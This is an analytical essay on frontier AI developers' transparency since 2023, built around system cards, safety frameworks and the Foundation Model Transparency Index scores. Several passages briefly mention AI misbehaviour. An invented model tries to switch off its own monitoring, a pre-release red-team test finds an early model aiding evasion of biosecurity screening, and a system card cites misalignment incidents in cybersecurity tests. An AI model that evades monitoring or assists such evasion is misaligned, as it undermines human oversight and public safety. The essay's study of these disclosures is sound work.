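# Whether Frontier AI Developers Have Become Less Transparent Since 2023

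## What frontier developers publish, and what would count as a decline

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and Meta belong to this group. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) notes that all four released new models within about a week in early September 2026. Elon Musk's xAI, France's Mistral and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek are at the frontier or slightly behind it, depending on who defines it. These companies build foundation models, which are large models that are trained on broad data and that customers adapt to many uses.

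Much of what outsiders know about frontier models comes from the companies that develop them, which choose what to publish within limits that some laws now set. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) uses "transparency" to mean the information that developers share about their models and practices. AI researchers also use the word for attempts to explain why a model gave a particular answer, which is a separate subject. Whether developers have become less transparent since 2023 depends on which information one counts and which month one starts from.

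### The documents

In a technical report, a developer describes how it built a model and how well the model performs. The report is formatted like a scientific paper, and its main audience is other researchers.

A system card covers a model's tested abilities, its risks and its safeguards. It descends from the model card, which *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed so that developers, regulators and prospective users could compare models on more than raw performance. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists the proposal's nine headings, which include training data. Most system cards describe only the model, according to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), although the word "system" implies that they also cover the access controls, logs and usage limits around it. Customers, safety researchers and officials read system cards, and a few commentators go through each new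 one section by section.

A safety framework sets out a company's plans and promises for assessing and reducing the most serious risks from its models, while a system card reports results. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Since then, 11 other companies have adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Regulators are important readers because several laws build on these frameworks.

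The risk report is newer, and Anthropic (2026) added it to the Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Under the version in force since July (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic has released and any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The company describes the ways its models could cause a catastrophe, the evidence on each, and the safeguards in place. It then judges the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic may redact passages for legal reasons or to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy, but it undertakes to disclose that each redaction exists.

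Finally, some companies file reports for an index, mainly the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of public disclosure. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the index team contacted 19 developers, and 14 supplied reports. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) collects the 13 reports for 2025. Companies filed seven of them, and the index team had to write the other six, including Anthropic's. The scorers are the first readers of these reports, but anyone can consult them.

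This variety can mislead anyone who tracks only one kind of document. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5.5 gave the company's overall rating of the risk from misalignment (a model acting on aims its makers did not intend) and referred readers to the August Risk Report for the supporting argument. Someone who compared only system cards might record that analysis as missing, although Anthropic had published it elsewhere. An item that moves to another public document is harder to find, which is a real drawback, but the company has not withdrawn it.

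### Three classes of information

Training details are facts about how a company made a model: the data, computing power, hardware, model size and architecture, methods and cost. A novelist needs these details to find out whether a company trained on her books, and so does anyone estimating how much electricity the industry uses.

Safety findings are the results of tests for dangerous abilities, misbehaviour and safeguard failures. They matter to governments, to safety researchers and to businesses deciding whether they can build on a model.

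The third class covers use and impact after release: how many people use a model, in which countries and for what, which governments buy it, and what harm follows. Some of this information appears in documents not listed above. For example, Anthropic's Threat Intelligence Report of September 2026 described misuse that the company had disrupted, including a surveillance system in Mali that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026), which recounts the report's findings, also points out that investors, governments, civil society groups and researchers make different decisions and so need different facts, which no single report will supply.

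These classes resemble the three domains of the Transparency Index but don't match them exactly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) sorts its indicators into "upstream" (34, on the resources that go into a model), "model" (30) and "downstream" (36, on distribution and use). The "model" domain includes both size and architecture and tests of risk. A company could therefore stop publishing its models' size and architecture, start publishing risk tests, and keep the same score for that domain.

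An invented example shows why the classes need separate accounts. Suppose a company releases a model called Heron 1 in 2023 with a 20-page technical report. The report gives the model's size, names its main datasets, states how many chips the company used and for how long, and spends one page on offensive language. In 2026 the company releases Heron 2 with a 200-page system card. One paragraph deals with training. Most of the rest covers tests for help with weapons, for hacking and for deception, including an awkward finding that the model sometimes tried to switch off its own monitoring. The company published almost nothing about use in either year. A scorer who looks for ten items in each class might get these results:

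| Items disclosed | Heron 1 (2023) | Heron 2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Training details (of 10) | 8 | 2 |
| Safety findings (of 10) | 2 | 8 |
| Use and impact (of 10) | 1 | 1 |
| Total (of 30) | 11 | 11 |
| Total if training details count double (of 40) | 19 | 13 |
| Total if safety findings count double (of 40) | 13 | 19 |

The same two documents show no change, a steep fall or a steep rise, depending on how many questions the scorer asks about each class. The novelist has lost nearly everything she could have used and a biosecurity official has gained a great deal, but a total score shows neither change. A page count would be an even worse measure, because it would show a tenfold improvement.

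Heron 2 is plausible. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the section on data and training starts on page 6 and the next section on page 7. Tests of the model's behaviour and safeguards fill most of the following 60-odd pages, and the assessment under OpenAI's own safety framework begins on page 71. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each major card, titled one entry in his notes on Anthropic's November card "The Usual Model Training Summary" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

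### Four questions to put to any disclosure

The first Transparency Index used a fixed search procedure to decide whether a company had disclosed a piece of information. Kevin Klyman, one of the index's lead authors, said in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) that if a rigorous search found nothing on an indicator, the company had not been transparent about it. The rule is strict but sensible, because an ordinary customer can't use a fact that a determined researcher can't find.

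Checking only whether a disclosure exists sets a low bar, so its specificity matters too. In its December 2025 *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI wrote that it had trained its GPT-5.2 models on "diverse datasets", including public information from the internet, information from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. OpenAI named no datasets and gave no quantities, and a similar description would fit almost any large language model. Wan and colleagues ask for details that a stock phrase cannot supply, namely the five largest sources, by volume, of each type of data.

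The third question is when the information was published. Safety test results help customers most before they have built products on a model, so the 2025 index gives credit for capability and risk evaluations only if the developer publishes them at the same time as the model. The documentation lag is the number of days between the public's first access to a model and the publication of its system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November 2026, the day OpenAI released the model, so its lag is zero. The card also has a change log. Companies revise these documents, so a reader in March may not see what a reader saw in November. Developers publish risk reports on a fixed schedule rather than with each release, so a new model can come out before a report covers it. Anthropic partly closes this gap by promising a separate analysis whenever it releases a model that it judges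 significantly more capable than those whose main risks it has already analysed in public.

The last question is whether an outsider can check the claim, and companies can allow this to different degrees. A company can publish the code and prompts behind a test so that others can repeat it, or give outside testers access before release. The biosecurity group SecureBio describes one such pre-release check in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It received access on 26 October, delivered first findings on 30 October and gave OpenAI a final report on 13 November, four days before release. With one layer of safeguards switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request. The public therefore has an account of the weakness and its repair from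 a source other than OpenAI, though SecureBio's summary did not appear until 2 December.

Safety findings are far easier to check this way than training details. Anthropic's policy lets outside reviewers of its Risk Reports criticise the company publicly but forbids them to disclose confidential information, such as a model's architecture, cost and size. Reviewers might therefore see these details without being allowed to share them.

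### What a fair comparison needs

A claim that a company has become less transparent compares two moments, and three things have to stay the same between them.

A comparison across years has to score the same item each time. If a scorer asks in the first year whether a company describes its data, and in the third year whether it names its five largest sources, a lower score may reflect only the harder question. Safety tests are also hard to compare. Campsie and colleagues observe that companies often test different things, and that even when they report the same benchmark they may use different versions, tools or settings. Some items are new, such as the GPT-6 Astra card's section on unintended communication between AI agents, a problem that hardly arose for the chatbots of early 2023. The section adds information, but it cannot make up for a fact about training that the company used to publish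 and now withholds.

The companies being compared must stay the same too. If two developers score 60 out of 100 every year and a third joins them with a score of 20, the average drops to about 47, though no company has withdrawn any information. A fixed panel, meaning the same set of companies in every year, removes this effect, but a panel chosen in 2023 leaves out developers that have become important since then.

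The models being compared have to be of the same kind. A company's most capable new model calls for fuller documentation than a minor update. OpenAI presented its GPT-5.2 document as an update and described its safety approach as largely the same as in the earlier GPT-5 card. Comparing a short supplement like that with the full report on an earlier flagship would falsely suggest a decline, as would comparing a model that anyone can download with one that customers can use only through the developer's servers.

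Whether a comparison shows a decline also depends on the month it starts. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report that left out the model's size, hardware, training data and most other facts about how the company had built it. That report is the largest piece of evidence for a decline if the comparison starts before its release, but if the comparison starts later, secrecy about training was already in place. Similarly, a company that published the size of its models until early 2023 and then stopped would show a decline in a count starting that January but no change in one starting in October.

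The first Transparency Index provides scores from October 2023, but Bommasani and colleagues wrote in its opening lines that transparency was already "on the decline", with GPT-4 as a leading example. The scores therefore describe an industry that, in their view, had already become less open to some degree, and they can't show how much it disclosed before. Starting in January 2023 instead makes the record on safety documents look better. No company had published a safety framework by then, so a count from January includes all of them, while a count from October misses Anthropic's. Anyone who says "since 2023" should specify whether they are starting before or after the GPT-4 report.

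### Open weights and candour

Open weights make a model only partly transparent, though people often take them as proof of transparency. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and publishing them lets anyone download, run and test the model. This makes outside checking much easier and reveals the model's size and architecture, but it doesn't reveal the training data, the cost or the developer's own safety tests. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for grading how complete a release is, therefore treats the documents on a model and on its data as separate components.

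In the 2025 index, two developers of open-weight models, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81 points out of 100, while three much more influential ones, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a model's popularity explained less than one per cent of the variation in how thoroughly its developer had documented it. Many of these open-weight models were also trained partly on the output of other AI models, which their model cards often don't disclose.

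Candour is narrower than transparency. It means publishing findings that make one's own model or company look bad. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. That was candid, but it revealed nothing new about how Anthropic trained the models. A company could also publish every detail of its hardware and energy use while withholding an embarrassing test result.

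The Transparency Index is meant to measure disclosure, not candour or good conduct. Rishi Bommasani, who led the first edition, told Stanford HAI that a company earns its point for disclosing that it pays workers less than a living wage, just as it would for disclosing something creditable. Candour is also much harder to score than transparency, because a reader who has only a card without bad news cannot tell whether the model is well behaved or the company left the bad news out.

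## Comparing the Transparency Index scores of 2023, 2024 and 2025

The Transparency Index is one of the few measures of AI companies that researchers have repeated over several years, so it is the obvious place to look for a trend. The companies in it averaged 37 points out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40.69 in December 2025. Stanford University (2025) announced the latest result as a fall from 58 to 40 and noted that the criteria had changed. No fourth edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the newest scores cover models that were current in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Meta's Llama 4, and exclude everything developers have published about later models.

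Much of the rise in the average score from 2023 to 2024 came from a new way of collecting information, and most of the fall in 2025 came from a change in which companies the index team scored. The averages therefore exaggerate how much the industry opened up and then closed again. A smaller decline remains after adjusting for the change in companies, and several developers have stopped publishing facts that they gave for earlier models.

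### How the index team scores a company

Every edition scores each company on a single flagship model and gives it one point for each of the 100 indicators it satisfies. There is no partial credit and all indicators count equally, so disclosing the cost of building a model earns the same one point as providing a change log.

Two researchers score each item independently and then discuss any disagreement. Wan and colleagues report that, for the 2025 edition, the researchers initially agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 items (100 for each of 13 companies), up from about 85 per cent in both earlier editions. They settled the other 138 items, about 11 per company, by discussion.

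The team then sends the provisional scores to the companies, which can contest them or supply more information. In 2025 companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, which accounted for almost all of a 9.71-point rise in the average score. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that sells models to businesses, gained 19 points. A score therefore depends both on what a company publishes unprompted and on how much effort it puts into dealing with the index team.

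Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which gives a reason for each score, shows how strict the scoring can be. Anthropic earned the point on web crawling because it names its crawler and explains how website owners can block it. It did not earn the point on methods for processing training data. Its system card mentions deduplication (removing repeated material) and classification, but introduces them with the word "including", so the scorers could not tell whether the list was complete. Anthropic also received no point for its instructions to people who produce training data, because the scorers could not tell whether it still used the instructions it had published in earlier research.

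Other careful scorers might have decided either case differently, so a change of a few points between editions is weak evidence. That applies to the drops between 2024 and 2025 for Amazon (2 points), Anthropic (5 points) and Google (6 points).

### Why the average rose in 2024

In 2023, the index team searched public sources for what ten companies had disclosed. For the May 2024 edition, it kept the same 100 indicators and the same standard for each, but asked developers to submit reports addressing every indicator. Companies could include previously unpublished information, which the reports then made public. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Without this information, the average would have risen by about 7 points from 2023, to about 44, instead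 of by 21.

AI21 Labs is the clearest example, because the index team scored it on the same model, Jurassic-2, both times. Its score rose from 25 to 75 in about seven months. During the exercise, the company published its first model card for Jurassic-2 and first disclosed the carbon emissions from building the model. Meta and OpenAI were also scored on the same models, Llama 2 and GPT-4, and the same questions, but Meta gained only 6 points and OpenAI only 1. Stanford CRFM (2024) reports that all eight developers scored in both editions improved, by 19 points on average. Nearly three-quarters of their combined gain came from AI21 Labs, Hugging Face and Amazon.

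These gains reflect real disclosures, but companies made them in response to a hundred direct questions from researchers, whereas the 2023 scores measured what companies had published without being asked.

The 2023 scores are also probably a little too low, because manual searches miss some information. In 2025, the team used an AI agent, a program that searches and reads documents on its own, alongside its human researchers for six companies. For an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant information that the humans had missed, and for 8 it missed information that they had found. The effect on the 2023 totals is probably smaller than one would expect from those figures, because not every find would have earned a point and companies had two weeks to object to their scores that year.

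### Why the fall in 2025 is not like for like

For the 2025 edition, the index team changed which companies it scored, which questions it asked and how it obtained many of the answers. The published scores are enough to work out how much the change of companies mattered.

Five of the 14 developers scored in 2024 do not appear in the 2025 edition: Adept, Aleph Alpha, Microsoft, Stability AI and the partnership of BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow. They averaged 62.6 points in 2024. The four newcomers averaged 21.5 in 2025, with DeepSeek scoring 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney 14 each.

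| Step | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 developers, 2024 scores | 57.9 | |
| Remove the five that left | 55.3 | −2.6 |
| Replace the other nine companies' 2024 scores with their 2025 scores | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| Add the four newcomers | 40.7 | −8.5 |

Only about 6 of the 17 points come from companies that the team scored in both years. The newcomers' low scores matter because DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI are important developers, but those scores cannot show a decline because the team had never scored these companies before. By contrast, the scores miss a step towards secrecy by Microsoft, which filed a report in 2024 but declined to take part in 2025.

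The questions changed even more than the companies did. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 36 are reworded, split or merged versions of old ones and 55 are new. Many of the revised indicators are harder. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one, but it now has to list the capabilities it specifically aimed for in post-training, the later stages in which developers refine a model's behaviour.

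Merging indicators can also lower a company's score. The 2023 list had separate indicators for a model's inputs, outputs, components, size and architecture. The 2025 list combines them into one, and a company earns that point only if it discloses all five. A company that discloses only the inputs and outputs would therefore earn two points on the 2023 list but none on the 2025 list.

Other changes made points easier to earn. The team now asks for the five largest data sources of each type instead of every source. It also gives credit to a company that lacks a figure, such as the energy used by a rented data centre, if the company says so and names the supplier it depends on for that figure. Wan and colleagues do not report scoring any 2025 models on the old list, which would have measured the net effect of the changes. The new list was probably harder overall, since they set out to make the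 index more demanding and more than half the questions were new to the companies. IBM still scored 95, the highest score in any edition.

The team also received fewer reports. It approached 23 companies for the 2025 edition, and 7 (30 per cent) agreed to file. In 2024, 74 per cent agreed, according to Bommasani and colleagues on the index's website. The companies that filed in 2025 averaged 54.1 points, compared with 25.0 for the six whose reports the team had to write itself.

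Part of this gap arises because companies that file can reveal facts that no outside search would find. But companies that decline to file may also be more secretive in general. Wan and colleagues test this with six indicators that cover items public by nature, such as downloadable weights or terms of use, so filing should make little difference to the score. Companies that filed earned 4.6 of these six points on average, and the others earned 3.5. The companies that filed seem to be more open, but their lead on these items is much narrower than their lead overall. Filing itself probably adds many points, although six items are a small sample.

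Two of the nine companies scored in both years, Anthropic and Mistral, filed in 2024 but not in 2025, so Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 is hard to interpret. Anthropic's smaller fall is easier to interpret because the company discussed its 2025 scores extensively with the index team. A change in filing cannot explain the falls at Meta and OpenAI, which filed in both years and lost 29 and 14 points respectively.

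### What happens when the companies stay the same

The scores below are for the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, six of which were also in the 2023 edition.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
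| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |

Wan and colleagues misstate two of the 2025 scores in passing, giving Meta 28 and Anthropic 43. Their average of 40.69 matches the scores in the table, which are 31 for Meta and 46 for Anthropic.

These scores support several fixed panels, and the choice of panel decides whether transparency has risen, fallen or stayed the same since 2023.

| Companies in the average | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2023 to 2025 |
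|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scored that year | 37 | 57.9 | 40.7 | +4 |
| Nine scored in 2024 and 2025 | – | 55.3 | 49.2 | – |
| Six scored every year | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 | +7 |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | 44.5 | 51.8 | 38.3 | −6 |
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | 41.3 | 49.0 | 40.7 | −1 |

The panel of nine companies is the broadest, but it covers only changes after 2024. Its average score fell by 6 points, as a 31-point gain at IBM and a 16-point gain at Writer, which sells AI models to businesses, partly offset losses at the other seven companies. The average for those seven fell from 54.0 to 39.4, and the median for all nine fell from 55 to 41.

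The six companies scored in every edition gained an average of 7 points between 2023 and 2025. All of that gain came from AI21 Labs, which rose 41 points from 25, and Amazon, which rose 27 points from 12. The other four companies lost a combined 25 points. The average is therefore weak evidence that frontier developers have become more open, because AI21 Labs is not a frontier developer and Amazon had disclosed very little in 2023.

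Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are the most relevant companies for judging whether frontier developers have become less transparent. Their average score fell by 6 points from 2023 to 2025, but with only four companies, a large change at one can determine the result, and Meta lost 23 points. Without Meta, the average hardly changes, because Anthropic's gain of 10 points and Google's gain of 1 nearly cancel OpenAI's loss of 13.

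Anthropic's score rose from 36 in 2023 to 46 in 2025. This comparison is more reliable than most of the others in one respect: the index team compiled the company's disclosures itself in both years, so the rise does not come from a switch to a company-written report. However, in 2025 the team had an AI agent to help it search, and Anthropic engaged closely with the scoring, so some of the 10-point gain may come from a more thorough search.

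Every panel shows a fall between 2024 and 2025. None of them corrects for the new questions, whose effect could be as large as the changes in score. For example, if the revised list of questions lowered a typical company's score by 6 points, correcting for it would leave the four frontier developers with no decline since 2023 and the six companies scored every year with a rise of about 13 points.

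This problem affects rankings less, because a harder test lowers every company's score without necessarily changing their order. Among the six companies scored every year, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. Some new questions may have favored other companies, but they are unlikely to explain such a large reversal on their own.

### Facts that companies no longer disclose

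A stricter comparison looks at the same companies on the same questions. Wan and colleagues check the nine unchanged indicators for facts that a company disclosed in 2024 but not in 2025. They give examples but no total. A reader could work one out starting from the item-by-item scores, which the index team publishes for 2024 in the Foundation Model Transparency Index's online repository and for 2025 in its report on each company.

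In the simplest examples, a developer disclosed a piece of information about an older model but not about a newer one. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of computing power for GPT-4 but named no provider for o3. In 2024, AI21 Labs said its training data contained 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), but it gave no figure for its newer model, Jamba. Amazon explained in 2024 how it labelled versions of its Titan models and promised to notify customers of new ones, but in 2025 it told the index team that it does not publicly disclose such a protocol for its Nova models.

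Some labels changed between editions. For instance, the 2023 list has "hardware owner" where the 2025 list has "compute provider", so the wording may not always have been identical. This matters little for OpenAI, because it supplied a name in one year and none in the next.

Other lost points are less clear evidence of secrecy. Meta reported in 2024 that it had used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. It lost the point for Llama 4 because it gave the type of chip and the total time, 7.38 million chip-hours, but not the number of chips. Chip-hours are arguably more useful, because they indicate how much computing the training took, while a chip count alone does not. Mistral lost the point for open weights because the team scored its downloadable Mistral 7B in 2024 and its closed model Medium 3 in 2025. Mistral did change how it released its flagship, but it did not withdraw any information about the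 older model.

The yes-or-no scoring can also miss a loss of detail. AI21 Labs stated in 2024 that it had trained Jurassic-2 on 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips. For Jamba, it reported about 1,500 processors, roughly 60 per cent of them Nvidia's. Its score on the item did not change, although the answer had become vaguer. The company also stopped disclosing training compute, energy use and carbon emissions, but it still had the third-highest total score in 2025.

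Wan and colleagues report that Meta and OpenAI also publish less than they used to about how their models behave and are used. In its technical report on Llama 2, Meta listed the kinds of harmful content it had considered, from terrorism to unqualified medical advice. It published neither a comparable list nor a technical report for Llama 4. OpenAI explained in its GPT-4 system card that automated classifiers flagged possible violations of its usage rules, reviewers checked the classifiers, and the company could warn, suspend or ban users. The passage on enforcement that Wan and colleagues quote from the o3 system card says only that the model can refuse to use the image-generation tool if a prompt may break the rules.

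These cases show that at least three companies, OpenAI, AI21 Labs and Amazon, stopped disclosing information that they had disclosed before. The index's new questions and new companies cannot explain this. However, the examples cannot show the net change, because Wan and colleagues chose most of them to illustrate losses. The examples also compare different models, so a company may have had a reason to be more guarded about the newer one.

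### Company choice and shared pressure

According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, and less on industry-wide incentives. The spread of scores supports this view. In 2025 IBM earned all 34 points in the upstream domain, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. IBM and Meta were 4 points apart in 2024 and 64 points apart a year later. If industry-wide incentives were the main influence, companies' scores should be closer together and change in the same direction.

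The most open companies are in a different position from the frontier developers, which weakens this argument. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs sell mainly to other businesses. These customers take on some of a model's risks when they build on it, and Wan and colleagues suggest that they therefore want more information about it. The four companies they class as business-focused averaged 68 points, against 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Business-focused companies therefore seem to share an incentive to be open, although Amazon, the fourth company in that group, scored only 39.

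IBM probably also had less to protect. It said its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million in total, far less than frontier developers spend, and Wan and colleagues observe that developers disclose the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most. IBM also prepared carefully for the index, writing almost every answer in the format of the team's sample answers. The Stanford institute that houses the index has partnerships with IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues disclose this and say it did not affect the scores.

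Comparing the large developers with one another is a better test of the argument. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that works on frontier AI safety and security. All five ranked in the middle of the 2025 index, from Anthropic in fourth place to Meta in ninth, with DeepSeek the only non-member between them. The five companies' average score was 38.0 in 2023, 49.6 in 2024 and 38.4 in 2025.

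The gap between the members' highest and lowest scores also narrowed, from 42 points in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 15 in 2025, mostly because Amazon's score rose from 12 to 41. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the forum coordinates what its members disclose. They suggest that the companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. The scores fit that explanation, but they could also have converged because companies of similar size and business independently copied one another's documents.

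Among the forum's members, Anthropic and OpenAI had the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators, and Amazon and Google on 82. Anthropic earned all but two of the points that OpenAI earned, plus 13 others. Random disclosure is too low a baseline for a fair test of this similarity. It would give two companies with Anthropic's and OpenAI's totals about 51 matches (0.46 × 0.35 for items that both disclose, plus 0.54 × 0.65 for items that neither does), but every company discloses some things, such as its terms of use, and almost none discloses certain others. OpenAI matched Google, a fellow member, on 78 indicators and Mistral, which is not a member, on 77, so membership by itself explains little of the similarity.

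On average, the members scored well below the other companies in the upstream domain and slightly above them in the downstream domain. Wan and colleagues attribute this to the members' greater caution about revealing how they build models and their larger resources for writing policies on use, privacy and model behaviour. A company can publish a detailed usage policy without revealing anything that would help a rival build a model.

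Meta is the exception, as it matched each of the other four members on fewer than 70 indicators and lost 29 points in a year when Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between 2 and 6. Industry-wide pressure cannot easily explain such a large difference between companies of this kind, so the emphasis on company choice seems right in Meta's case.

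## Tracking which training details are withheld

An index total combines a hundred dissimilar facts, so tracking individual facts from one model to the next is a more direct test of whether companies withhold more than they used to. The eight training details that matter most to outsiders are the number of parameters (a model's weights), the architecture, the number of training tokens, the data sources, the computing power, the hardware, the energy used and the cost.

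OpenAI published most of these training details in 2020 and almost none in March 2023. Google made the same change between April 2022 and December 2023. Anthropic has never published them for its Claude models. Meta and the Chinese open-weight developers still publish several, though they say little about where their data came from.

### OpenAI from GPT-3 onwards

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), contains enough detail for a well-funded rival to attempt a copy. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, using Nvidia V100 chips in a Microsoft cluster, and the training took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations (single steps of arithmetic). The paper also lists the five datasets in the training mix and their shares: filtered web pages from the Common Crawl archive (60 per cent), pages gathered by following links (22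 per cent), two collections of books (8 per cent each), and English Wikipedia (3 per cent).

OpenAI even reported that it had tried to remove test questions from the training data, but that a bug left some in and retraining the model would have cost too much.

The paper still left out some training details. OpenAI called the book collections Books1 and Books2 and described them only as internet-based, so a novelist in 2020 could not have found out whether her work was among their 67 billion tokens. The paper also omitted the cost of training and the total energy used. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) later used OpenAI's measurements to calculate that training used 1,287 megawatt-hours and produced 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

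OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) devotes one paragraph to how the company made the model. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the standard design for language models. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token in public and licensed data, then adjusted it using human feedback. Citing competition and safety, OpenAI wrote that it would leave out further details about the model's design and size, the chips and computing power used, how it assembled the data and trained the model, and anything "similar". That list names or implies six of the eight items. OpenAI neither mentioned nor published the other two, energy and cost.

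The report does include one result that depends on the missing numbers. It plots the curve OpenAI used to predict GPT-4's final error rate from much smaller models, which used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But the chart's horizontal axis sets GPT-4's computing power to 1, so readers can see what fraction of that power each smaller model used, but not how much GPT-4 used. OpenAI also planned to share more technical details privately with outside advisers.

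OpenAI was already withholding information about its models before GPT-4. It released no technical report for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT in November 2022. With GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI for the first time published a technical report stating that it left out details such reports usually include.

Little has changed since, partly because OpenAI was already disclosing so little. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes the record on later models as scattered across system cards, launch posts and model pages. OpenAI did not disclose the size, token count or computing power for o3, its flagship model in spring 2025, and it no longer named its cloud provider. The section on data and training in the 2026 GPT-6 Astra card is about a page long.

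### Google from PaLM to Gemini

Google was at least as open as OpenAI before 2023. In *LaMDA* (2022), a paper on an early chatbot model, it reported using 1,024 of its own TPU chips for 57.7 days at 56.5 per cent of their top speed. It also showed the multiplication behind its totals of 3.55 × 10²³ operations and 451 megawatt-hours, so readers could check them.

Three months later Google was similarly open about PaLM, its next large model. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of language models, records that PaLM had 540 billion parameters and that Google trained it on 780 billion tokens from web pages, books, Wikipedia, news, computer code and social media conversations. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022) gives Google's hardware figures of 6,144 chips for 1,200 hours and 3,072 chips for another 336 hours, with estimated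 emissions of 240.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) could compare the size and training computation of models from OpenAI, Google and DeepMind because several laboratories published these figures. PaLM, for example, took about eight times as much computation to train as GPT-3. Nobody could make the same comparison from official figures for the leading closed models of 2025.

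In May 2023, two months after the GPT-4 report, Google withheld the size of PaLM 2. Google's *Gemini* (2023), published that December, gives parameter counts for the two Nano models, designed to run on phones and similar devices, but not for Pro or the flagship, Ultra. Instead of giving the number of training tokens, Google cited a published method for matching the amount of data to the size of a model, but readers can't use it to work out the number of tokens without knowing the model's size. Google named the types of chip but described the number used for Ultra only as a large fleet.

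Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a sparse mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Google trained the family on several pods of 8,960 chips each. The chips spent 93.4 per cent of the run computing, and Google repeated about 0.25 per cent of the steps because it suspected that faulty hardware had corrupted them. These details are useful to engineers who run large clusters, but they aren't enough to estimate the electricity used, because Google did not say how many pods it used or for how long.

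In November 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gave less detail about hardware and more about data. Google wrote that it had used TPUs but did not give their generation or number. It gave no energy figure under the sustainability heading, though it had given one for LaMDA almost four years earlier. The card now lists licensed material, data from users of Google's products and AI-generated text among the types of training data. The type of document may explain some of the difference, since a model card is normally shorter and less technical than a full report. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* has since listed a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon, with a date of 13 October 2026.

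| Item | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) | o3 (2025) | PaLM (2022) | Gemini Ultra (2023) | Gemini 3 Pro (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | No | No | 540 billion | No | No |
| Architecture | Detailed | Type only | No | Detailed | Partial | Type only |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | No | No | 780 billion | No | No |
| Data sources | Five datasets with shares | Broad types | Broad types | Six kinds | Broad types | Broad types, longer list |
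| Computing power (operations) | 3.14 × 10²³ | No | No | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Hardware | Chip type | No | No | Chip type and number | Chip types | "TPUs" |
| Energy or carbon | 1,287 MWh (published 2021) | No | No | 240.5 tonnes of CO₂ | No | No |
| Cost | No | No | No | No | No | No |

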